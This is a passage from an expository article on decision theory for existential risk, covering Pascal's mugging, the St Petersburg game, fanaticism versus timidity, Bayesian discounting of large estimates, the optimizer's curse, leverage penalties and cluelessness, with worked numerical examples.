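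Much of Thorstad's objection about cumulative risk also no longer applies if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and zero after that, for a total of 27.1%. If people lower this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points, the total falls by 0.0081 points, which is most of the original reduction, because only two more dangerous centuries follow.

It is harder to tell whether the danger is temporary. One possible reason to think so is that people may settle other planets, so that a disaster on one might spare the rest, but distance would give little protection from a hostile AI that could travel between them. Another is that advanced AI might either destroy humanity soon or help it to control every other danger. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis that the danger is temporary is probably false.

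Supporters of the spending can answer that the assumption that the danger will end only needs some chance of being true. Suppose that $250 billion lowers this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points, and that 10^28 people will live if humanity survives and the danger then ends. Even if the chance that it ends is one in a trillion, the money saves an expected four lives or so per dollar. The case for the spending then depends almost entirely on a possibility that its supporters may think very unlikely.

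Uncertainty about a constant risk per century, r, does not make N large. If every value of r between zero and one is equally likely, the chance that humanity survives n centuries is 1/(n + 1). Humanity then has a one-in-ten-million chance of lasting a billion years, and the expected value of an endless future is infinite. But removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains only f × v, where v is the value of a century, because that result holds for every value of r. N is therefore large only if the risk falls or the value of a century grows.

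Researchers have extended the model to 20 combinations of risk and growth. Some include a risk that declines gradually, or several dangerous periods separated by safer ones. In some, the value of a century grows with the cube of time, or grows quickly and then levels off. The extension also varies how long a cut in risk lasts. The value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 cases, but it could be infinite if the risk could fall to zero. A critic objected to one of the standard settings, a risk of one in 10,000 per year after the danger has passed, because it nearly rules out a long future. At that rate, the chance of surviving another million years is only about one in 10^43.

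### Which futures an effort rescues

Even if some futures are enormous, averting an extinction may not lead to one of them. N has to be the average size of the futures in which humanity survives because of the effort, which can be very different from the average across all futures in which humanity survives.

Suppose that 1% of the worlds that survive this century are stable enough to go on to 10^16 lives, and the other 99% die out after ten billion more lives. The average is about 10^14 lives. But the stable worlds would probably have survived without extra help. If the effort saves only worlds from the other 99%, its N is ten billion, one ten-thousandth of the average. An effort that also made the surviving worlds more stable, for example through a treaty that countries continue to keep, could have an N well above the average.

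## Where expected value leads when probabilities are tiny

Suppose the effort in the running example begins one second before the deadline. In the linear model, its chance of averting the catastrophe is then about 1.6 × 10^-11, or 1 in 63 billion. Starting then saves about an eighth of a being in expectation if N is 8 billion, and about 160,000 beings if N is 10^16. Someone who ranks options by expected value and accepts the larger N should therefore choose that last second of effort over a rescue certain to save 100,000 people.

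The straight line must be wrong so close to the deadline, because no project achieves anything in one second. But the calculation shows that the decline has little effect on the choice between options once N is large. One alternative might be a rescue that is certain to save a million people whenever it begins. If N is 8 billion, the rescue becomes the better choice three months before the deadline. If N is 10^16, it becomes the better choice only six seconds before, when the effort's chance of success has fallen from 1% to one in ten billion. The decline still determines how much is lost by waiting. With N at 10^16, each second of delay loses 160,000 beings in expectation, and only 160,000 of the original 10^14 remain at the last second.

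*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a forum post, warns against arguing that the future is so vast that "we can basically ignore the probability". A 10^-20 chance of a payoff of 10^40 has the same expected value as a certain payoff of 10^20, but few people would consider them equally good.

### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

In a Pascal's mugging, acting on a stranger's incredible promise or threat has a higher expected value than any ordinary option. The name comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his example, from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

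Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. The stranger's story takes many bits to describe, so its initial probability is very low. But changing the number of victims from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3 adds only one symbol. The threat can therefore grow enormously while its probability hardly falls, unless we add a rule such as a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less probable the more lives would depend on one person if it were true. Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that would follow the calculation without the common sense that leads a person to dismiss the threat, and he had no solution.

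The best reply to Pascal's wager is that the infinite payoffs from rival gods can cancel out because they are all the same size. That reply is weaker here because finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. A commenter on the post thought they would match, since refusing to pay might be just as likely to save the victims. Someone else answered that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and that with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a slight difference is enough to favor paying.

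*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep the promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to deliver so large a sum. This defence works as long as the probability falls at least as fast as the offer grows.

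The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected net gain is 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake, if he made one, was to give the same probability to promises of every size. Yudkowsky's version shows why giving larger promises lower probabilities might not help, because a probability based on complexity falls more slowly than the promises grow.

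Neither version depends on infinite values, and a mugging can work without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

The St Petersburg game removes the stranger altogether. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the game saves two lives; on the second, four; on the third, eight; and so on, doubling each time. The expected number of lives saved is

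1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is infinite. Anyone who ranks options by expected value should give up the certain rescue of all 8 billion people alive for one play of the game. Half the time the game saves only two people, and its chance of saving 8 billion or more is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

Every probability in this game comes from a fair coin, so gullibility can't explain the result. The game also shows that a gamble can have infinite expected value even though each of its outcomes is finite. But it needs payoffs with no upper limit, while Bostrom's mugger needs to offer only one large payoff.

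### What fanaticism claims

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

V can depend on ε and v, so a fanatic does not have to accept every long shot. If value has no upper limit, ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism, because a chance ε of any V greater than v/ε has a higher expected value than a certain v. For the last-second chance to rank above the certain rescue of a million people, V must be more than about 6.3 × 10^16, roughly six times the larger N in the running example.

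A more cautious rule may still be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which people can give a good outcome less weight than its probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, the last-second effort beats the certain million only when V is more than about 4 × 10^27, a much larger number but still a finite one. Avoiding fanaticism requires something stronger, such as an upper limit on value or a rule for ignoring small probabilities.

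Fanaticism also has a version for losses, called negative fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID and her grandfather will be there. She probably has an allergy, so her sacrifice is probably pointless, but it may still be right. Negative fanaticism extends this reasoning to all losses and all probabilities above zero. It holds that for any loss and any such probability, there is some larger loss that is worse to risk at that probability than the first loss is to suffer for certain.

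### Fifty thousand swaps with the devil

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story to show how reasonable steps can lead to fanaticism. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. He then keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
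|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 24,856 | 10^24,856 | 1.6 × 10^-11 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 1.9 × 10^-22 |

After 24,856 swaps, the person's chance of survival is as small as the last-second effort's chance of success. After 50,000, the person has given up a certain year of life and is almost certain to die that night, even though each swap looked excellent on its own.

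The general argument does not depend on these numbers. It assumes that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. From any certain payoff, we can then build a series of gambles, each better than the last, that reaches any probability above zero in a finite number of steps. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the final gamble is better than the certain payoff. This conclusion is called fanaticism, or "recklessness" by Beckstead and Thomas.

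Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the two assumptions. Someone who rejects the first is "timid". They hold that, for some payoff x and some pair of probabilities as close together as one likes, no finite payoff at the lower probability is better than x at the higher one. Someone who rejects the second denies that "better than" is transitive.

Denying transitivity lets a person approve of every swap and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But then each of the 50,001 tickets is worse than some other ticket, so there is no best choice. If the person will pay a small fee for each improvement, the devil can keep selling them swaps around the circle until they run out of money. Wilkinson thinks the best arguments against transitivity assume several different kinds of value, and so have little force where only the number of happy lives counts. Beckstead and Thomas are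 not inclined to give up transitivity, but they accept that the problems with the alternatives are a reason to take denying it more seriously.

### What it costs to refuse a swap

A timid person must refuse at least one bargain like the devil's, however many years he offers. Wilkinson acknowledges that some people will find this refusal easier to accept than fanaticism. The stronger arguments against timidity concern what else the refusal commits them to.

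Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine, if set off, saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. The next one saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. Each new machine almost always saves ten times as many people as the one before, and its worst outcome is only one life lower, so each seems clearly better. The thousandth improved machine saves 10^1003 lives 99% of the time and nobody otherwise, so the overall chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify this fall has to identify which of the thousand changes failed to make the machine better.

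Timidity also makes choices depend on distant places that nobody can affect. Suppose people here can choose between a small project and a large one, and another galaxy may contain n lives whichever they choose.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives created by the small project | 0 | n | 0 |
| Lives created by the large project | N | 0 | 0 |
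| Total with the small project | n | n | 0 |
| Total with the large project | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. The large project then offers a trillion times as many new lives with a trillion times the probability, so it seems obviously better. In total, though, the small project gives n lives with probability p + q, while the large one gives many more lives with the slightly lower probability p. A timid person sometimes refuses this kind of exchange. For some values of n, p and q, that person will not rank the large project above the small one, only because of how lives in the other galaxy happen to be distributed.

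Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Someone might think that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10^20 people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no one-in-a-trillion chance, however many people it could save, is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If the number of people in both options is multiplied by 1,000, they no longer think the long shot is better, although the probabilities and the ratio of lives are the same.

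To avoid this inconsistency, they could hold that no number of lives at a probability of one in a trillion is better than even one life for certain. But somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must then be two almost identical probabilities where an astronomical number of lives at the lower one is no better than a single life at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both positions more absurd than fanaticism. Someone who thinks that people may reasonably become more cautious as the stakes rise will find the change of ranking much less troubling than such a sharp distinction between almost identical probabilities.

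### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's main argument adapts an old objection to the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives affect the average. It seems absurd that anyone should have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have a child.

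People who reject fanaticism face a similar problem even if they add up well-being instead of averaging it. If adding the same fixed amount of past value to every option can change how they rank the options, what they should do depends directly on how well life went in ancient Egypt. If it can't, their ranking can still depend on how uncertain they are about how well life went there.

Stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle, can favour a tiny probability of a vast gain over a certain small one. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose the choice is between a certain gain of v and a long shot with probability ε of a vast gain V, and the value of everything in the past is unknown. The certain gain lifts the total to a given level only if the past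 fell short of that level by v or less. The long shot does so with probability ε if the past fell short by V or less. If the past's value is so uncertain that it is unlikely to lie in any particular narrow range, the long shot has the better chance of reaching every level. It is then the better option by stochastic dominance, even for someone who would not rank it higher if they knew the past's value.

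With the type of distribution Wilkinson uses, comparing the last-second chance with a certain 1,000 lives requires uncertainty with a spread of about 6 × 10^13 lives. Nobody is that unsure about ancient Egypt, and Wilkinson concedes that a person may know enough about it to avoid the problem. The rest of the universe is a more realistic source of uncertainty. Wilkinson cites Christian Tarsney's argument that the unknown number of inhabited planets creates enough uncertainty to make many long shots better than the safe option. If so, opponents of fanaticism who accept stochastic dominance may have to take such gambles anyway.

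In another version, the uncertainty is about the Indus Valley Civilisation, and years of research could resolve it. Opponents of fanaticism know that, whatever they discover, they will then judge the long shot no better than the certain gain. But until they do the research, they must judge the long shot better to respect stochastic dominance. Wilkinson considers it deeply irrational to hold a judgement that one knows any further information would overturn.

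### Russell's coins

Russell agrees that these arguments are instructive but is not persuaded by them. The argument about the other galaxy depends on a principle he calls Separability: if X is better than Y, then X together with some distant gamble A is better than Y together with A. He shows that Separability contradicts stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

Let W be a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8, ... happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7, ...). W is clearly better than either X or Y. By Separability, W both here and in a distant galaxy is therefore better than X here and Y there.

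Russell then links the outcomes with a bonus coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life, and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap places. Each game keeps its specified probabilities, but X and Y together now always create exactly twice as many lives as W. For example, if W creates four lives, one of them creates one and the other seven, for a total of eight, the same as two copies of W. The two combinations are therefore identical in every case, although Separability implies that one is better.

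Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must allow exceptions to Separability, so the timid are not the only ones whose rankings sometimes depend on distant galaxies. The timid are still worse off in one respect, because their violations of Separability arise in gambles with only three possible outcomes, while Russell's contradiction needs infinitely many. Ranking by expected value satisfies Separability as long as the number of outcomes is finite.

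A similar problem affects the Indus Valley argument, which assumes that people should already make any judgement they know they would make after learning more. Russell holds that this principle also conflicts with fanaticism. For example, two separate St Petersburg games are equally good before either is played. But once the first has been played, a fanatic who ranks by expected value would prefer the second, whatever finite payoff the first produced. So fanatics know in advance that learning more will change their ranking.

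Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true. One can still argue for it from restricted versions of both principles, with stronger supporting assumptions.

### What it costs to accept every swap

The St Petersburg game is better than every one of its possible results, so a fanatic who has played it will pay a little to exchange the result for another unplayed game, and will do the same when the new result arrives. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, includes such money pumps among the arguments against fanaticism. The ranking is also odd in itself. It seems that anything better than all the possible results of a gamble should be better than the gamble, but then the game would be better than itself.

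Beckstead and Thomas prove that this problem does not depend on expected value. A fanatic can always choose a payoff x1 so large that a half chance of it is better than a given certain payoff, then an x2 so large that a quarter chance of it is better than x1 for certain, and so on. A game that offers all these payoffs at those probabilities is better than getting any one of them for certain. The proof's only other assumptions are transitivity and the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

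Ranking options by expected value is also difficult when value is unlimited. A version of the St Petersburg game that always pays one extra life is plainly better than the original, but both have the same infinite expected value. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing has infinite expected value, as with the coin toss in Pascal's wager. If every option carries such a chance, expected value can no longer rank a rescue above doing nothing.

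Fanaticism also brings back Pascal's wager, which the argument for early action seemed to avoid by keeping N finite. For any certain good, a fanatic holds that some finite payoff at a tiny probability is better. An infinite payoff at the same probability is at least as good as that finite one, so it is also better than the certain good.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build an excellent but finite society or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as it becomes more and more hopeless. Fanaticism may have little practical effect for people today, because preventing extinction may also be the best way to keep any infinite possibilities open. But the main reason to prevent a catastrophe would become the tiny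 chance that somebody later finds a way to create infinite value, rather than the billions of lives at stake.

The forum post *Why I'm a Fanatic* attributes such results to the strangeness of infinite mathematics rather than to a flaw in fanaticism. That is a reasonable answer to some puzzles about infinite sums, but it is less convincing in the case of the imagined descendants, who go wrong by giving infinite value a small but positive probability. Current cosmology does not justify setting that probability to exactly zero.

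### How much weight intuition deserves

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson gives the example of choosing whether to spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death or on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of one day making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson defends the research but admits that his intuition favours the bednets.

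He distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, many people judged an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk. These are clear mistakes, but they involve probabilities that matter in ordinary life, so they do not show that disregarding a chance of 1 in 63 billion is also a mistake. Barrett replies in *In Defence of Moderation* that the conviction that fanaticism is wrong grows stronger with reflection, which one would not expect of a simple bias.

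The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people live only once, and too briefly for gambles with tiny chances of success to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, so a policy of taking such gambles can do well across all those decisions. But humanity can go extinct only once, and the last-second chance would need about 44 billion independent attempts to have a 50% chance of at least one success.

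Even people who think fanaticism is probably false may have trouble ignoring it. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who wants to create as many apples as possible but is unsure whether the number they could create is unlimited or capped at 100 trillion. That person will plan mostly for the unlimited case, because far more apples are at stake if it is true. Beckstead and Thomas derive a similar result for moral theories. If a person weighs moral theories as expected utility theory weighs ordinary possibilities, giving any credence to a fanatical theory makes their preferences fanatical. But here too, a small probability of huge stakes decides everything, so the result may be better evidence against weighing theories that way. A person who acts on the theory they find most probable avoids the result.

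There may also be a middle position. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences do not run in circles, that a weak form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. But arguing for even a weak form of fanaticism requires premises that are easier to dispute. The paper therefore suggests that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should allow incomplete preferences, which do not rank every long shot against every certain good. One second before the deadline, such a person could decline to rank the effort above or below the certain rescue of 100,000 people. The effort would still save 160,000 lives in expectation, but that would not settle what to do.

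## Reasons to distrust a very large estimate

Someone who ranks options by expected value can still refuse the mugger, or the last second of effort, if the numbers in the calculation are wrong. Thorstad's corrections apply to N, but others apply to nearly any very large estimate.

### Adjusting an estimate towards the ordinary

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), a blog post by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging five stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more. A website that ranks beers adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

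Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. A person starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the value of an action before seeing any estimate of it. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a variance of s0². An analyst then produces an estimate, x, with a normally distributed error of variance se². By Bayes's rule, the adjusted value is

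x × s0² / (s0² + se²)

A very precise estimate hardly changes, while a very rough one shrinks almost to zero.

Karnofsky supposes that in a Pascal's mugging the error in an estimate x is as large as x itself, so the true value could easily be zero or 2x. If s0 is 1, the adjusted value is x/(1 + x²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, 10 becomes about 0.1, and 1,000 becomes about 0.001, so above 1, a larger estimate gives a smaller adjusted value. Karnofsky welcomes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than an equally unsupported threat to harm 100.

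This adjustment can be far larger than an ordinary allowance for error. Someone who assumed a 99.99% chance that an estimate of one million was worthless, and otherwise took it at face value, would reduce it to 100. Karnofsky's formula reduces it to one millionth.

Better evidence makes the adjustment smaller. If four analysts independently arrive at 10, each with an error of 10, the average of their estimates has an error of 5 and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 0.38. With a hundred analysts, it rises to 5. This works only if their errors are independent. If they all copied the same guess about N, averaging would not remove the error in that guess.

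### How the shape of the prior changes the answer

Bigger claims count for less only because of two assumptions. One is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error were 3 for every claim, the formula would always divide the claim by ten, and a claim of 1,000 would still give an estimate of 100.

The other assumption is the normal prior, which makes extreme values almost impossible. Under this prior, the chance that an action is more than ten standard deviations better than average is about one in 10^23, and the chance that it is more than 1,000 standard deviations better is about one in 10^217,000. Someone with this prior is nearly certain, before seeing any evidence, that no action does a thousand times as much good as an ordinary one. That is hard to believe, because a successful vaccine can save millions of people. In a comment on the post, Ord objected that the right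 prior for a Pascal's mugging is neither normal nor log-normal.

The table compares the normal prior with two that have fatter tails. With the log-normal prior, the logarithm of an action's value is normally distributed, and values typically differ from 1 by a factor of three. With the power law, the chance that an action is worth more than y is 1/y², for any y above 1. In these two rows, the estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three.

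| Prior | Estimate of 10 | Estimate of 1,000 | Estimate of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with an error as large as the estimate | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Log-normal | 4.3 | 43 | 1,350 |
| Power law | 3 | 164 | 164,000 |

With the log-normal prior, the adjusted estimate rises with the size of the claim, but much less than proportionally. With the power law, any large estimate keeps about a sixth of its value. If N is 10^16, the unadjusted estimate for an effort that begins today is 10^14 beings saved. If one life is the unit of value, the normal prior reduces this to 10^-14 of a life, the log-normal prior to about 14 million lives, and the power law to about 16 trillion. People therefore need to agree on a prior before they can use the adjustment to judge whether the effort is worthwhile.

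Karnofsky does not think people can usually write down a prior for how much actions accomplish. He relies on an intuitive sense of this, drawn from many kinds of experience, and admits that intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. His case for preferring well-supported estimates is stronger than his case for discounting a large estimate by any particular amount.

### Choosing the option that looks best

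Even unbiased estimates can mislead someone who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. That option is more likely than the others to have an error in its favour, so on average it turns out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. In their example, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of one. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high. With 100 such options, the highest estimate would be about 2.5 too high on average.

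Suppose a funder compares 100 equally good efforts against existential catastrophe, and each estimate of p0 is typically wrong by a factor of three. The best-looking effort will seem about 16 times as good as it is. If its estimated chance of success is 1%, the true figure is about 0.06%, and starting today saves an expected 5 million or so of 8 billion beings instead of 80 million. The overestimate is smaller if some efforts are much better than others. That result still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

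Smith and Winkler recommend "disciplined skepticism", a Bayesian adjustment similar to Karnofsky's. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and share the same prior, the adjustment lowers them without changing their order. The funder should still choose the same effort, but a day's delay does less harm than it seemed to. The order can change if some estimates are more uncertain than others, as when a funder compares efforts to prevent extinction with bednets. Informal comparisons are also subject to the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, because they too involve uncertain judgements and a search for the best option.

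After a sixteenfold correction for the optimizer's curse, the expected number of beings saved is still about 6 trillion when N is 10^16. The correction matters a great deal when N is 8 billion, but it is not enough on its own to rebut arguments based on astronomical stakes.

### The chance of having so much influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a correction that grows with N, the number of beings at stake. If N beings exist, only a few of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. Before considering any evidence about who they are, people should therefore put their chance of being in such a position at no more than about 1/N. This leverage penalty offsets the factor of N in the stakes, so a mugger can't raise the expected value by promising to save more people.

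In *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) for five dollars. When the victim refuses, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. Under the leverage penalty, the victim must still disbelieve him, because his claim starts with a prior probability of one in a googolplex. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of a claim, so overcoming that prior takes on the order of 10^100 bits, far more than a human brain could ever receive. The victim would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation if the theory implied that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

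Yudkowsky then noticed that the victim might pay anyway. If the torn sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability that he is honest from 1/N to a billion/N. Paying five dollars then saves a billion lives in expectation, although the victim remains almost certain it will save nobody. The value of the offer depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N. Yudkowsky found this reasoning suspiciously clever.

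He suggested combining the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity, because with the leverage penalty alone, every possible number of lives adds about one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite. He also thought that anyone who saw strong evidence for something they had considered almost impossible should ask whether their prior was wrong, instead of mechanically updating it. He admitted that this is not strictly coherent, but considered it reasonable for people who cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs. He regarded the problem as open.

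The penalty is much easier to overcome for existential risk. Yudkowsky supposes that the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived share responsibility for 10^80 future centuries of life. The prior chance of being one of those humans is then about 10^-68, which takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. He thinks looking around a room provides enough, since very few of the beings who will ever live have the experiences of an early human on Earth. If N is 10^16, his method gives a prior of about one in 10,000, and 13 bits are enough. But this evidence shows only that a person lives at an influential time, not that a particular effort would succeed.

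Critics object that a prior should describe the world, and that people should not choose one just to avoid unwelcome results. The leverage penalty also depends on the number of people affected, so it does not apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the extra days of life to Pascal himself. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post that defends using priors to discount huge payoffs, concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking.

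### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with the formula

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is also one in 1,000, the overall probability is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

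Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Long arguments offer more opportunities for error. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

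The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. The safety case took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe a world that such collisions had destroyed. Their own estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva. Nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify a figure that low. A better defence is several independent arguments, as in the Large Hadron Collider's safety report, so that a disaster would require all of them to fail.

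The possibility of error can also raise the estimate of a very small probability. Suppose someone calculates that an effort has a 10^-20 chance of averting a catastrophe. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong, and the effort would have a one-in-a-million chance of success in that case, the overall probability is about one in a billion. With N at 10^16, the effort saves 10 million beings in expectation instead of 0.0001. The possibility of error lowers a more ordinary estimate only modestly. If there is an even chance that the argument for a 1% chance of success is worthless, p0 falls to 0.5%.

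Karnofsky objected that Ord and colleagues were using the kind of adjustment he had warned against, in which a small chance of a very different answer has a large effect on the result. Ord replied that the method was consistent with Bayesian probability but used a different prior. Their disagreement is again about how probable extreme outcomes are before anyone makes a calculation.

If no argument is certain, the argument that dropping a pencil is safe could be wrong, so dropping one has some chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses balance. As with the mugger's threat, the balance would have to be exact. When N is 10^16, a difference of one in 10^15 between the two probabilities is worth ten lives. Assuming a balance is reasonable for pencils, since nobody has evidence either way, but people can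 foresee how most efforts to avert a catastrophe might do good and harm.

### Efforts that may do harm

Research on dangerous viruses can lead to vaccines, but also to a laboratory leak. Suppose that a research programme lowers existential risk by six percentage points through better vaccines and raises it by five points through possible leaks. The net reduction is one point, as in the running example, so starting today saves 80 million of 8 billion beings in expectation. Now suppose that both figures are wrong by a tenth, and the true ones are 5.4 and 5.5. The programme then adds 0.1 points of risk, an expected loss of 8 million beings. If this effect also shrinks linearly to zero at the deadline, delaying the programme by a year saves 400,000 beings in expectation instead of losing 4 million.

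The errors matter less if they have a common cause. If the analyst had overestimated both effects by about a tenth, the correct figures would be 5.4 and 4.5, and the programme would still reduce the risk by 0.9 points. So an analyst can know the difference between the effects more accurately than either effect.

A larger N does not help anyone decide whether to run the programme. With N at 10^16, the first revision changes the estimate from 10^14 beings saved to 10^13 lost.

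Uncertainty about whether an effort helps or harms can also make waiting worthwhile. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an effort lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 40% chance that it raises it by one. On average it lowers the risk by 0.2 points, so starting today saves 16 million beings in expectation. If a year's study would reliably show which is true, people could wait and start only if the effort was helpful. By then its benefit would have fallen to 76 million beings, and a 60% chance of that is worth 45.6 million. In the linear model, waiting would be better than starting today even if the study took 13 years. This reverses the advice to start at once, although few real studies could settle such a question so reliably.

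### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

Even an effort that clearly lowers one risk has other effects that nobody can trace. It changes which laws governments pass, which technologies people develop and who is born, and some of these effects may last as long as humanity does. In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that we know too little to tell how the probable effects of two actions will differ, except over a fairly short time. Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness. Most of what a large N counts lies in the distant future, so someone who has no idea whether an effort's long-run effects are good or bad overall has no basis for multiplying p0 by N.

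One response is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out. This is less convincing when there is evidence on both sides but no clear way to weigh it. A person might then have only a range of probabilities. If p0 could be anything from −0.1 to 1 percentage point, the expected result could be anything from 8 million beings lost to 80 million saved, and the expected-value rule alone would not determine whether to begin the effort.

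In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney answers a narrower version of the objection, that people's influence on the future fades too quickly to matter. People can have a lasting effect without predicting the details of history, because some states tend to persist. If humanity goes extinct, it will probably stay extinct, and if it survives the next thousand years, it may last much longer.

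To measure the fading, Tarsney compares $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with the same amount spent on global health, which would save about 333 lives. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but surviving the next thousand years, its chance of doing so would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10^-14.

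He then supposes that some event will eventually cancel the benefit. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might have taken its place if it had died out sooner. If such events happen at a rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit lasts until time t is e^(−rt). The table shows the ratio of the good done by spending on existential risk to the good done by spending on health.

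| Rate of cancelling events, per year | If humanity settles space | If humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
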